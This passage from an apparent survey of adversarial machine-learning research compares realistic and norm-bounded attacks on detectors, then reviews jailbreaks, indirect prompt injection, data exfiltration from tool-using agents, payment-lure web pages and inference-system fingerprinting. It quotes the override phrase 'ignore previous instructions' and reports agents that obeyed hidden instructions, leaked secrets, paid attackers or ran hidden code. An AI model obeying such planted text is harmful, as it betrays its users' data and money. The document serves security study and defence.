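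Malware is a different case because AIMED moved files roughly two thousand times as far as PGD did, and in a different direction. By the formula for a linear detector, a cosine of 0.39 would extend robustness only to attacks about two and a half times the norm limit, which is far too little to cover AIMED's changes.

The two measures don't explain why botnet detectors gained more than text classifiers. The text attacks were almost equal in strength but gave only partial protection, while FENCE pushed Neris and Virut examples about four times as far as PGD did, and the protection was complete. Dyrmishi and colleagues offer other reasons. Both botnet attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, so a model that learned not to rely on it was safe from both. In the text task, the misspelled sentences clustered in a few places in the model's internal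 representation, while the sentences altered with synonyms were more spread out. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers arrived at them after seeing the results, so nobody could have used them to predict which task would benefit.

Both measures are also of little use to a developer who has no realistic attack to compare against. A developer with a handful of realistic examples, perhaps from past incidents, could check whether the unrealistic attack perturbs inputs in the same direction before hardening the model.

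### Attacks on tables

A good deal of the later work concerns tabular data, meaning records with named fields such as loan applications or traffic statistics. Much of it comes from the same Luxembourg group. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, define the allowed changes as the norm ball minus everything that breaks the rules of the data:

$$\Delta(x) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; x+\delta \models \Omega\}.$$

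The rules $\Omega$ specify which fields the attacker can't change, what values a field can take, and how fields depend on one another. In credit scoring, for instance, a person can't have more open accounts than total accounts. By this definition, $R$ lies inside $B$.

The attack turns each rule into a penalty, which for the accounts is $\max(0,\ \text{open} - \text{total})$, and uses gradient ascent to maximize the model's loss minus the sum of the penalties. After every step, it recalculates any field that is a fixed function of others, and it halves the step size when progress stalls. If this search finds nothing, the attack switches to a slower genetic search.

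Measured robustness depended as much on the strength of the search as on the rules. On a phishing dataset, one network classified 93.6% of the phishing addresses correctly. An earlier gradient attack that obeyed the same rules reduced this to 91.9%, the new gradient attack to 10.9%, and the new attack combined with a genetic search to 8.9%. On botnet data, the new gradient attack had no effect on any of five networks, but the genetic search reduced one network's accuracy to 0%. Testing with only the earlier attack would have wrongly suggested that the models were robust under a realistic threat model.

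The group then hardened the networks with ordinary PGD, which does not enforce the rules, and attacked them with the method that does. Each cell shows robust accuracy before and after hardening.

| Network | Phishing addresses | Credit scoring | Botnet traffic | Intensive-care survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9 → 56.7 | 7.9 → 70.3 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 45.9 → 65.1 |
| RLN | 10.8 → 56.2 | 0.0 → 63.0 | 94.0 → 97.1 | 60.9 → 66.6 |
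| VIME | 49.5 → 69.8 | 2.4 → 10.4 | 40.8 → 94.0 | 50.3 → 52.1 |
| STG | 58.0 → 90.0 | 53.6 → 12.1 | 95.3 → 95.1 | 63.8 → 45.2 |
| TabNet | 11.0 → 91.8 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.2 | 5.3 → 58.4 |

The gains on phishing are large, as expected, since a model that is robust throughout a norm ball should resist any attack inside it. But this requires full robustness on the ball, and adversarial training provides only part of it. In several cases it also ruined the network. After adversarial training, TabNet recognised only 0.0% of the bad loans and 0.2% of the botnet traffic, even without an attack.

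All these figures cover only the inputs an attacker would want to disguise, so a network that called every address phishing would score 100% before and after any attack. TabNet's accuracy on unaltered phishing addresses rose from 93.4% to 99.5% with hardening, and part of its 91.8% may come from flagging more addresses, including harmless ones. Those false alarms matter as much to a network operator or a bank as missed attacks do.

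Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) extended the comparison to more than 200 models in *TabularBench*. For models with standard training, they found no relation between robustness to attacks that ignore the rules and robustness to attacks that obey them. After adversarial training with synthetic extra data, a linear relation appeared for three of the five network designs. They conclude that ignoring the rules overstates robustness. This result comes from the scoring, since a larger set of allowed changes must contain at least as many successful attacks as any part of it. The benchmark counts an attack that breaks a rule as a failure, so the model gets credit for withstanding the many invalid records that an attack ignoring the rules produces.

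*TabularBench* uses the malware collection that Dyrmishi and colleagues had prepared, with 17,584 files and 24,222 features. The rule-obeying attack lowered the five networks' accuracy by at most two percentage points, even without hardening. Simonetto and colleagues called the models completely robust and left malware out of their study of better defences. Yet AIMED, editing real files from the same collection, had got about 24% of the detected malware past a random forest. The models differ, so this is not a clean comparison, but the distance limit is the most likely reason for the gap. AIMED's changes are enormous by any norm, so a benchmark that only allows changes within a small ball excludes them, however carefully it enforces the other rules.

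Simonetto and colleagues use the $L_2$ norm to measure what a human checker would miss, and they keep it because nobody has tested the alternatives for tabular data against human judgement. This measure makes sense for a bank whose staff review applications, but much less sense for a malware scanner whose feature lists nobody reads. The intensive-care data has the older problem of lacking a plausible attacker, since it's hard to think of anyone who would want a hospital's model to predict that a dying patient will live. An earlier preprint, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), took more care over the attacker, with ten scenarios that vary what the attacker knows about the model, the training data and the rules.

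### Learning the rules from the data

For most datasets, nobody has written down the rules that a realistic record must satisfy. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) finds them automatically with a technique from database research, which looks for combinations of values that almost never occur together, such as a web page on which all links are empty but a fifth of them lead to other sites. The attack perturbs a record, gradually freezes the fields that matter least so that few change, and then uses a logic solver to adjust what is left until the record satisfies the rules.

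Mined rules can fail by rejecting genuine records or by accepting impossible ones. On a bank's marketing data, the 5,000 rules that Ben-Tov and colleagues chose accepted 88.3% of genuine records and caught 75.1% of records in which the researchers had broken a known relation. An older method produced 51,000 rules, which accepted 99.1% of genuine records but caught only 7.9% of the broken ones. Earlier researchers had used the older rules and concluded that constraints make a model much harder to attack, with attacks succeeding at most 60% of the time on phishing data. CaFA succeeded 87.6% of the time under the same type of rules, so much of the apparent protection had come from the weakness of the earlier attacks.

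They also tested whether their vectors correspond to real pages. They took 11 recently reported phishing pages, computed an evasive vector for each, and used it as a recipe for editing the page and its address by hand. At best, six of the 11 pages (about 55%) got past the detector while looking the same as before. The mined rules did no better than a version of the attack that only kept the number of changed fields small. Changing one field disturbs fewer dependencies than changing five, so the number of changed fields, which is an $L_0$ measure, was a decent guide to what an attacker can build. A norm is more useful as this kind of guide than as a limit on the attacker. The study covered only 11 pages and a detector that looks at ten features, so it doesn't show how often the attack would work elsewhere.

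### Outside the limit and across norms

Geometry gives little reason to expect that an image model's robustness under one norm will extend to others. The largest $L_2$ ball that fits inside the CIFAR-10 benchmark's $L_\infty$ limit has a radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, because an attacker can put the whole $L_2$ budget into a single colour value. The $L_2$ benchmark allows 0.5, about sixteen times as much. Conversely, an attacker who changes every value equally can move each by only about two brightness levels under the $L_2$ limit, but by eight under the $L_\infty$ limit. A model that is perfect on one benchmark could in principle fail on most of the other.

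Experiments suggest that only a little robustness carries over to attacks outside the norm. Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018, citing earlier tests, that training only on $L_\infty$ adversarial examples gives limited robustness under other distance measures. Gilmer and colleagues had reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 0% by changing background pixels without a limit. On tabular data, Simonetto and colleagues raised the attacker's $L_2$ limit for the phishing dataset from 0.5 to 5. The accuracy of the adversarially trained TabNet network fell to 0%, while the best version also trained on synthetic data stayed above 40%. Robustness beyond the tested limit therefore depends on how the developer trained the network, and a score at 0.5 doesn't measure it.

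A larger ball, or several balls of different shapes, could make $B$ cover $R$, but a ball that large may contain inputs whose true label has changed. Bartoldson and colleagues found that this happens with some photographs even at the usual limit. The problem is even clearer with loan applications. Near an applicant who will default there may be another with a slightly higher income and fewer debts who will repay, and a lender wants the model to tell them apart. Simonetto and colleagues assume in their 2023 preprint that a perturbed record keeps its label, but if the applicant has really paid off a debt, the changed record is not an attack.

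### Who found which weakness

Researchers who stayed within the norm bounds found the best-known failures of norm-bounded research, though its critics sometimes write as if advocates of realistic attacks had found them. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one leading machine-learning conference, all of which were claimed to resist attackers with full knowledge. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, keeping to the distance limit that each paper had set. They remark that adversarial examples are often easy to find outside a threat model, and that finding them inside it shows the original tests were inadequate.

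Their main technique deals with defences that clean an input with some function $g$ before passing it to the classifier $f$. If $g$ has no usable gradient, PGD gets stuck. But a cleaning step leaves its input nearly unchanged, $g(x) \approx x$, so the attacker can run the real $g$ forwards and pretend, when computing the gradient, that it did nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})} .$$

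The gradient is slightly off at each step, but these errors hardly matter over many steps. For defences that randomise the input, the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws. The six broken defences kept between 0% and 9% accuracy. These figures leave out adversarial training, which several of the papers had proposed combining with their defences. The seventh kept 55% on handwritten digits. The adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues, one of the two defences without the flaw, kept 47%.

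| Weakness | Who showed it | Did it take a realistic attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Defences that only hid the gradient | Athalye and colleagues | No |
| Scores too high because each team chose its own attacks | Croce and Hein | No |
| Labels that change inside the limit | Bartoldson and colleagues | No |
| A limit that excludes what attackers of image systems would do | Gilmer and colleagues | Yes |
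| A limit that is wrong for software | Pierazzi and colleagues; Quiring and colleagues | Yes |
| Pictures that change before they reach the network | Xiao and colleagues; Quiring and colleagues | Yes |
| Hardening that fails against real malware edits | Dyrmishi and colleagues | Yes |

The rows differ in whether the weakness lies inside $B$, where a better search will find it, or in the choice of $B$, which no search inside $B$ will reveal. This division doesn't match the one between computer security and machine learning. David Wagner, one of the three researchers who broke the 2018 defences, works on computer security at Berkeley, and security researchers have long attacked defences on their own terms. Most of the team that asked for realistic attackers in 2018 worked at Google Brain.

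### What the cheap test is worth

Supporters of norm-bounded tests can point to the upper rows of that table. If each defence had come with its own scenario, its developers could have dismissed every attack as something a real adversary wouldn't do. SABRE's developers made a similar argument even with a norm limit in place.

However, the norm ball is a necessary test for security only against attackers like the image uploader. For software, the theorem of Pierazzi and colleagues implies that the limits on an attack should follow from what the attacker can build.

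Dyrmishi and colleagues found that realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example as unrealistic ones. For text, the realistic attacks took 0.57 or 0.7 seconds instead of 0.15, which is no great obstacle. For malware, AIMED took 45.3 seconds, compared with 0.002 for PGD. At that rate, one pass over the roughly 6,000 malicious files in the training set would take more than three days, and ten passes, as in the botnet training, would take about a month. Someone also has to invent the attack, write its rules and build a sandbox to run live malware in, and little of that work transfers to the next domain. Ben-Tov and colleagues know of no method that generates attacks on real objects across domains.

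The time needed to generate realistic examples is mainly a burden on the defender. In the three tasks, an attacker needed at most about four attempts on average to get one example through, which would take three minutes at AIMED's speed. Hardening with unrealistic examples would save the defender the most time on malware, where realistic ones take longest to generate, but it failed completely there. It worked perfectly on botnet traffic, where FENCE takes under a second.

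Hardening a model takes far more examples than testing one, though. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested their malware detector on 1,069 files, which took AIMED about thirteen hours, and found a weakness that the norm-limited attack in *TabularBench* missed on the same collection of files. Developers can usually test a model against realistic attacks even when training on them would take too long.

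## Attackers and inputs when the target is a language model

Realistic tests of a malware detector are slow because every altered program must still run. Someone typing into a chatbot does not face this constraint, because the language model behind it accepts any text as input. A language model is a network that reads text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Both attacks are possible because the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved page in a single stream of text. Training teaches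 the model to give the developer's instructions priority, but nothing enforces that priority. Researchers often use the terms jailbreak and prompt injection interchangeably, as Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM in the Middle*, but the two attackers have little in common.

### Two attackers with different limits

Write $s$ for the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), $u$ for what the user types and $f$ for the model. A jailbreaker attacks $f(s,u)$ and can set $u$ to any string he likes. Someone who injects instructions controls only a passage $p$, which he adds to a document $d$. Other software, written $g$, fetches and processes the document, and the model computes

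$$f\big(s,\; u,\; g(d+p)\big).$$

He usually knows neither $s$ nor $u$, and he has no say over $g$.

| | Jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | A stranger whose text the model reads |
| What he controls | The whole request, and every later one | One page, email or file |
| What he needs from the model | A useful answer | An action, or a false answer to somebody else |
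| Who might notice | An automated filter | The user, other readers of the page, a filter |
| What happens to his text on the way | Usually little | Software may skip it, shorten it or strip parts out |
| Feedback | He reads each answer and tries again | Often none |

Most of the four constraints that Pierazzi and colleagues listed do not apply to a jailbreak. The attacker can make any change, his text does not have to pass for an ordinary message, and he needs no method for turning a vector back into a real object, because he types the input himself. Preserved semantics still matters, but in a different way. A malware writer has to check that his altered program still steals passwords, while a jailbreaker can wrap his question in any story, however silly, and only has to check the model's answer.

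An attacker who uses injection is again constrained, because the passage has to end up in a document that the software retrieves, survive whatever the software does to it, and often stay out of a person's sight. In the classification of Gilmer and colleagues, injection resembles spam or malware, since the attacker can write anything around a payload that has to work.

### Jailbreaks that people share

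Security researchers rarely get to watch attackers develop their methods, but jailbreakers often work in public. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The team, most of it at CISPA, drew on 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites for exchanging prompts and two existing datasets. They identified 1,405 prompts as jailbreaks, mostly from users' tags, such as "Jailbreak". Three people checked a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly with one another.

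The researchers sorted the jailbreaks by wording into 131 families, most with fewer than nine prompts. Prompts in the earliest large family tell the model to play a character called DAN, for "do anything now", who has no rules. Others claim to switch on a developer mode or set the question in a fictional world. The average jailbreak was 555 tokens long, one and a half times the length of an ordinary prompt. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Members of one Discord community asked each other not to post their prompts in public, to avoid detection. The collection omits any prompts that more careful attackers kept private.

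Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest families. They used GPT-4 to write 30 questions for each of 13 kinds of request that OpenAI's policy disallowed, then asked six models every question five times with each prompt, for a total of 107,250 trials per model. They counted a success only if the model answered the question, so explaining what a botnet is when asked how to build one counted as a failure.

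These results are for models from 2023. GPT-3.5, which then ran ChatGPT, answered 41.0% of the questions without a jailbreak, 68.5% with the average jailbreak and 99.8% with the best one. The prompts had mostly targeted ChatGPT, but the best ones also succeeded in at least 91% of trials on four other companies' models. One of these models, Dolly, answered 85.7% of the questions without a jailbreak, so its high rate is little evidence that the jailbreaks worked.

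In November 2023 OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT, and about 71% of the tested prompts succeeded against it less than a tenth of the time. Shen and colleagues then replaced some of the words in the most effective prompts. Changing 1% of the words raised the success rate from 47.7% to 51.7%, and changing 10% raised it to 85.7%. Testing the new version only on prompts already in circulation would have overstated its robustness. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues had criticised evaluations of image defences for the same mistake.

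Not everyone who jailbreaks a chatbot is an attacker in any useful sense. In mid-2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 people in Britain who used a chatbot at least weekly, and reported the results in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025). Of the 834 who answered the question, 231 (28%) said they had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had refused. They gave three reasons about equally often: testing the chatbot's limits (129 people), entertainment (121) and wanting a particular piece of information (120). Some gave more than one.

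The survey's broad definition of jailbreaking included simply trying again after a refusal. One participant was writing a novel and wanted a gory scene. Another thought the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe most cases better than "jailbreaking". The survey shows that many ordinary users push against refusals, but not how many of them would do harm with the answer. A threat model for severe misuse needs an attacker with a harmful purpose and the means to carry it out.

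### What replaced the norm

A norm measures an input's distance from an original, but a jailbreak usually has no original. Researchers therefore describe attacks on language models mainly by their success rate, the number of queries and the readability of the text. Each of these measures involves its own assumptions about the attacker.

A success rate depends on the questions, who judges the answers and which attacks go into the average. The 68.5% from Shen and colleagues is an average over 55 prompts, but an attacker would pick the best one. The figure also includes questions that the model would have answered anyway. Jailbreaks sometimes lowered the rate. One prompt made GPT-3.5 play an erotic character. In that role it refused to write campaign emails because they weren't its purpose, but it wrote them when the researchers asked without the jailbreak. A jailbreaker whose prompt works 30%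 of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. Someone who plants instructions on a web page may get only one attempt per visitor but can have many visitors. If 100,000 agents read the page and 1% follow the instructions, the attacker has 1,000 victims.

Query limits rely on each attacker doing his own search and on the company counting his attempts. These conditions fit trial-and-error attacks on a detector better than they fit jailbreaks, because one person can find a working jailbreak prompt and share it with everyone. Shen and colleagues found five prompts that succeeded in more than 95% of trials on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest had been online for over 240 days, and anyone who copied it would usually have needed only one query.

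Researchers set readability limits on attacks because of a third kind, the optimised suffix, which is often gibberish. A program adds a string to a forbidden request and alters it piece by piece, using the model's gradients to choose changes that make a compliant answer more likely. This attack most resembles the image attacks, and it needs access to the weights of the target model or a similar one. The jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected did not need that access because people wrote them by hand in ordinary sentences.

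A filter can look for gibberish by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text surprising. Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in the Machine*, tested such a filter among other defences. For a text of $t$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10, and if every token has a probability of 0.0001, it is 10,000. Because the measure is an average, 20 such unlikely tokens in a text with 500 ordinary ones raise it only from 10 to about 13, so a filter does better to check short stretches separately.

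The readability limit assumes that a person or a filter rejects odd text. That is reasonable for a company that runs a perplexity filter, though the filter may also reject source code or a rare language. The filter does nothing against handwritten jailbreaks, which Shen and colleagues found to be close in meaning to ordinary role-playing prompts. A suffix attack shows that a model has a weakness, as a norm-bounded attack on an image does, and a defender with access to the weights may well want to run one, but it poorly represents what most jailbreakers do.

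### Instructions in a web page

*Not what you've signed up for* (2023), a study from Saarbrücken, introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". Greshake, Endres and colleagues, including Sahar Abdelnabi, Thorsten Holz and Mario Fritz, asked what an outsider could do to a person whose assistant reads web pages or emails. They started from the harms that computer security already classifies, such as data theft, fraud, malware and loss of service, and built an example of each.

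| Scenario | Where they showed it |
|---|---|
| The assistant coaxes the user into giving his real name and passes it on through a link | Bing Chat and a test application |
| It recommends a phishing page or a malicious download | Bing Chat |
| It gives false summaries or hides a particular newspaper | Bing Chat |
| It becomes slow or useless | Bing Chat |
| A comment in a software package changes the code it suggests | GitHub Copilot, with little effect in larger projects |
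| An email makes it send the same email to the user's contacts | Test application |
| It fetches new orders from the attacker's server | Test application |
| It stores the instructions in its notes and obeys them again in a later session | Test application |

Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, ran on GPT-4 and could answer questions about a web page the user had open beside it. The researchers wrote their instructions into HTML comments, which a browser doesn't display, and opened the pages from their own computer. To avoid harming anyone, they never put an injection on the public web. The experiment therefore shows that Bing Chat followed instructions hidden in a page a user had opened, but not how often a search would have led it to such a page.

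Their most telling result is that the software around the model affected whether attacks worked. At the time, Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed a known jailbreak, but its filter did not stop the same kind of text when it arrived through a web page. Testing the model alone, or testing only prompts typed into the chat window, would have missed this. In GitHub Copilot, which suggests code, the surrounding software selects a few snippets from the programmer's files to show the model, and this often made the planted comment ineffective.

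Greshake and colleagues measured no success rates, arguing that a rate would depend on what the user asks, how the conversation develops and whether the user believes the answers. They said that most of their prompts were easy to write and often worked on the first try, and that they left their spelling mistakes in to show this. Their work shows that the attacks were possible with little skill in early 2023, and that the worm and the remote control were possible at least in a simple imitation of a product.

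These scenarios describe a specific attacker, such as a government that wants to identify journalists working on a sensitive subject and plants text where they are likely to look. The attacker has to hide the text only from people, and a web page can contain text that a browser never displays. This is easier than hiding a command in a recording, for which Schönherr and colleagues needed a model of human hearing.

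### Keeping a secret with tools attached

The harm grows when the assistant is an agent, a language model connected to tools such as email and file storage that can take several steps on its own. Evertz and colleagues, a CISPA team that includes Schönherr and Eisenhofer, studied whether an outsider could use an agent to steal private data. Their attacker can change the content of one tool, for instance by sending an email, but not the model or its system prompt. The attacker's goal is to make the agent fetch data from another tool and pass it on.

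People disagree about what counts as private, so the researchers put a secret string in one of the tools and told the agent never to reveal it. They count a leak when the string appears in the agent's output, which is easy to check. This test misses a secret that the agent paraphrases or encodes. It may also count an answer that only the rightful owner sees, although the formal definition requires that the attacker can observe it.

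In a first trial by Evertz and colleagues, a user asked an agent to summarize an email. The email contained instructions to find a file with a password in Google Drive and send the password to the attacker. The attack succeeded in 198 of 200 attempts against two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. For the main experiment, the researchers built ten agents from openly available models and gave them simulated email, notes, a calendar and cloud storage. They tried 14 kinds of attack across 20 combinations of tools, with 100 attempts on each combination.

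Every agent leaked the secret at least once. Most gave it up in 1% to 7% of cases when the attacker simply asked for it, and the attacks multiplied the rate by between 1.3 and 8. Larger models leaked more than small ones, partly because small models often failed to use the tools at all. Five defences, including the perplexity filter, cut the attacks' success rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7. Even then, the larger of the two Llama 3.1 models (70 billion parameters) leaked the secret in about 24% of trials.

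Evertz and colleagues also separated the model from its tools. They first put the secret in the system prompt of a model without tools, then moved it into a single tool that the model could call.

| Model | Leaks without tools | Leaks with one tool |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 14.6% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 22.4% | 63.0% |

The second column supports the security researchers' demand to test whole systems, since the same model leaked the secret nearly three times as often in one of the two cases. In this comparison the attacker's text arrived as the user's own input, so the comparison measures the effect of adding a tool, not the danger of a planted email. The rates exclude trials in which a tool call failed, roughly 10% in the main experiment. They also describe open models from 2024, in a simulation with a defence prompt and a four-digit secret.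 The relation between the two columns is likely to hold for longer than the percentages.

An attacker's opportunity depends on how people set up their assistants. In Grosse and Ebert's 2024 sample, 39% of those who used a chatbot at work had given it material they had not written, and 24% had connected it to another program. Only 12% had done both, which is the combination an injection needs. Access has probably widened since. A 2026 consumer survey by the investment firm Menlo, quoted in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, found that 36% had given an agent access to their email and 20% to financial accounts. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so they don't measure a trend.

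### What the hardware gives away

Attackers can also use a model's answers to learn about its inference system, the software and hardware that run it. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026), Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, from Rieck's group in Berlin, set out to identify three parts of this system: the engine that manages requests, the library that computes attention (one of the model's main operations) and the type of graphics chip.

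Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation slightly changes its result, and different chips and libraries use different orders. In one of the researchers' examples, a sum whose exact value is 1 came out as about 0.99999994 on one Nvidia chip and 0.99999905 on another. Such differences add up over billions of operations. They usually don't change the text, but when two words are almost equally likely, a tiny shift determines which one the model picks. When asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, the same model gave "yes" a probability of 0.38 on one system and 0.56 on another.

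The attack works like this:

1. Set up every combination of components that the target might use. The researchers built 30.
2. Send each system prompts that put the model close to a tie or make it use a particular part of the machinery, such as very long texts or requests to repeat a sentence 100 times.
3. Turn the replies into numbers and train a classifier to recognise the components.
4. Send the same prompts to the target and classify its replies.

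The classifier identified every component correctly when the model always picked its most likely word, and for one model 113 prompts were enough. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, which makes the components harder to identify.

| Component | Guessing | No randomness | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% |
| Attention library | 17% | 100% | 71% | 46% |
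| Graphics chip | 33% | 100% | 78% | 58% |

Temperature controls how random the model's output is. When the output was random, the researchers sent each prompt 50 times, so even 113 prompts required 5,650 queries. That is a lot for one account, though a patient attacker could spread them out.

The researchers clearly state the attacker's aim and access. The attacker has ordinary chat access, knows the model and its system prompt, and wants to learn which engine is running in order to exploit a known fault in it. A customer could use the same method to check that a provider uses the hardware it advertises. The attack requires a copy of each candidate system, which the researchers acknowledge rules out the private systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They tested three small models and did not break into any system, so the method supplies only the first step of an attack.

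### Injection on the open web

Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public incident database and found no attack that stemmed from adversarial examples. Prompt injections are easier to find because attackers have to leave them where a model will read them. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes two searches of the web for them, which Google and the security company Forcepoint published in April 2026. Google scanned an archive of two to three billion pages a month. Some of the planted text was a joke, such as an order to tweet like a bird, or a harmless request to check facts. The rest was meant to manipulate search results, steal access keys or delete files. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but this relative increase doesn't show how common such pages are.

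Forcepoint found ten different payloads on live sites. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, one contained complete instructions for a $5,000 payment through PayPal, and another only told the model to credit a particular consultant and recommend his services. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint noticed the same templates on several sites and suspected shared tools.

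The security company Zscaler examined one scheme more closely. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported its findings, and SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* gives the details. A website offered a fake software library and used search-engine tricks to attract programmers. Off-screen text told any AI agent to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency, 0.0012 ether. Zscaler gave a test agent a browser and a payment tool and ran it with 26 different models, four of which paid. The attacker's real wallet had received some money, but never the amount the page asked for, so there is no sign that the page had collected money from any agent.

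By August 2026, criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). Researchers have meanwhile kept breaking real products. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four successful attacks on agents by research teams within ten days in July. One involved poisoned memory, which Greshake and colleagues had shown only in a test application. In a test of the agent Manus, researchers at Salt Labs hid code in an email using an unusual encoding. The agent warned its owner only after running the code. Manus's developer has since fixed the flaw.

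Searches have found injection attempts, and the attacks work on some current products, but few victims have been publicly confirmed. Grosse and Ebert also describe actual exploits as rare. The searches are biased towards crude attacks. Forcepoint looked for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which a careful attacker would avoid. Google left out social media, and neither search covered private email. The phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined had a similar gap. The scarcity of known victims is weak evidence that injection seldom works, and stronger evidence that nobody has yet profited from it on a scale that victims would report.

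### Whether the three demands are now easier to meet

Language models made it almost trivial to meet the demand for realizable modifications. An altered sentence doesn't need a compiler, an emulated phone or a sandbox, and Shen and colleagues could use prompts that real people had written. For injections, a researcher can copy a payload from a live website and run it, as Zscaler did.

The attacker is easier to describe for an injection than for a jailbreak, because an injection's payload usually reveals what the attacker wants. A jailbreak is so simple that the same prompt may come from a bored teenager, a novelist or a criminal, and all three count equally toward a success rate. To claim that a jailbreak is dangerous, a researcher has to say what the person could do with the answer that they couldn't do before, which the prompt alone doesn't show.

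Deployed systems have become harder to study in one respect. Anyone can attack a public chatbot, but its owner can change the model, the filters or the system prompt at any time, and outsiders can't see what changed. Greshake and colleagues warned that their Bing Chat results might not be exactly reproducible. Researchers who want stable conditions build their own agents from open models, as Evertz and colleagues did, but then have to argue that these agents resemble the product. Wimbauer and colleagues found that even the same model with the same instructions can answer differently on another chip. This will hardly matter for most attacks, but one that only just succeeds on the researcher's machine may fail on the company's.

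## Whether security research on language models meets its own standard

Small details of an experiment, such as the chip or the exact version of a model, can change its result. Security researchers had criticised robustness benchmarks for proving less than people claimed, and some of them then checked their own field for the same fault. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring et al., 2020) lists ten common mistakes that can make learning systems for security look better than they are. Rieck and three of the four researchers who had evaded DREBIN were among its authors.

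### Ten pitfalls from before language models

The ten pitfalls follow the stages of a project.

- *Collecting data.* The sample doesn't represent the real problem (sampling bias), or the labels are wrong (label inaccuracy).
- *Building the system.* The model trains on information it wouldn't have in practice (data snooping), learns patterns that have nothing to do with the task (spurious correlations), or has settings that the researchers tuned on the test data (biased parameter selection).
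- *Measuring performance.* The researchers leave out simpler competing methods (inappropriate baseline), choose a measure that hides errors such as false alarms (inappropriate performance measures), or forget how rare attacks are (base rate fallacy).
- *Deployment.* The researchers test only in the laboratory and don't discuss the practical limits (lab-only evaluation), or they ignore attacks on the learning system itself (inappropriate threat model).

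Six reviewers looked for these pitfalls in 30 papers published at the four leading security conferences over the previous decade. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. Every paper had at least three pitfalls. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers, and data snooping in 73%. Lab-only evaluation and an inappropriate threat model each affected more than half.

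The warning against lab-only evaluation closely matches the demand to study the deployed system. The warning about threat models is further from the demand for a concrete attacker. Arp and colleagues tell researchers to assume an adaptive attacker and to use white-box attacks where possible, following Kerckhoffs' principle, but they don't ask whether anyone would mount such an attack. On this point they are closer to Carlini than to the critics who wanted plausible attackers.

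They also measured how much the pitfalls matter. A widely used recording of a botnet infection came from a laboratory network of three computers and nine smart devices. On that recording, a neural network caught 88.2% of the attack traffic at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows caught 99.6%, because the simulated attack sent so many packets. A real attack would probably make up a tiny share of the traffic.

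Some of the evidence came from data that the same researchers had used or published. Android datasets, including DREBIN's, tend to take harmless apps from Google's store and malware from elsewhere. In one test the address play.google.com was among the five strongest signs that an app was harmless. When the malware came from Google's store too, DREBIN's detection rate fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. The Braunschweig team had tested its methods for disguising who wrote a program on programming-contest files, which had a similar flaw. Contestants paste personal templates into every solution and leave most of the template code unused. Removing the unused code from the test files cut the accuracy of both methods of identifying authors by 48%, so the methods that the team had fooled relied heavily on that code. Retraining recovered most of the loss.

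### Nine pitfalls for language models

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) lists pitfalls in research that involves language models. Arp, Quiring and Christian Wressnegger, who had worked on the earlier list, contributed to this one, as did Schönherr and Eisenhofer.

The team searched eight conferences, four in security and four in software engineering, and kept all 72 security papers from 2023 and 2024 in which a language model was essential. Just over half examine the security or safety of the models themselves. The rest use models for jobs such as finding or repairing bugs. Two of the fifteen reviewers read each paper independently and then compared notes. A larger group decided the 25 ratings out of 648 on which a pair could not agree.

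The table counts a paper if the reviewers found the pitfall wholly present, partly present or likely.

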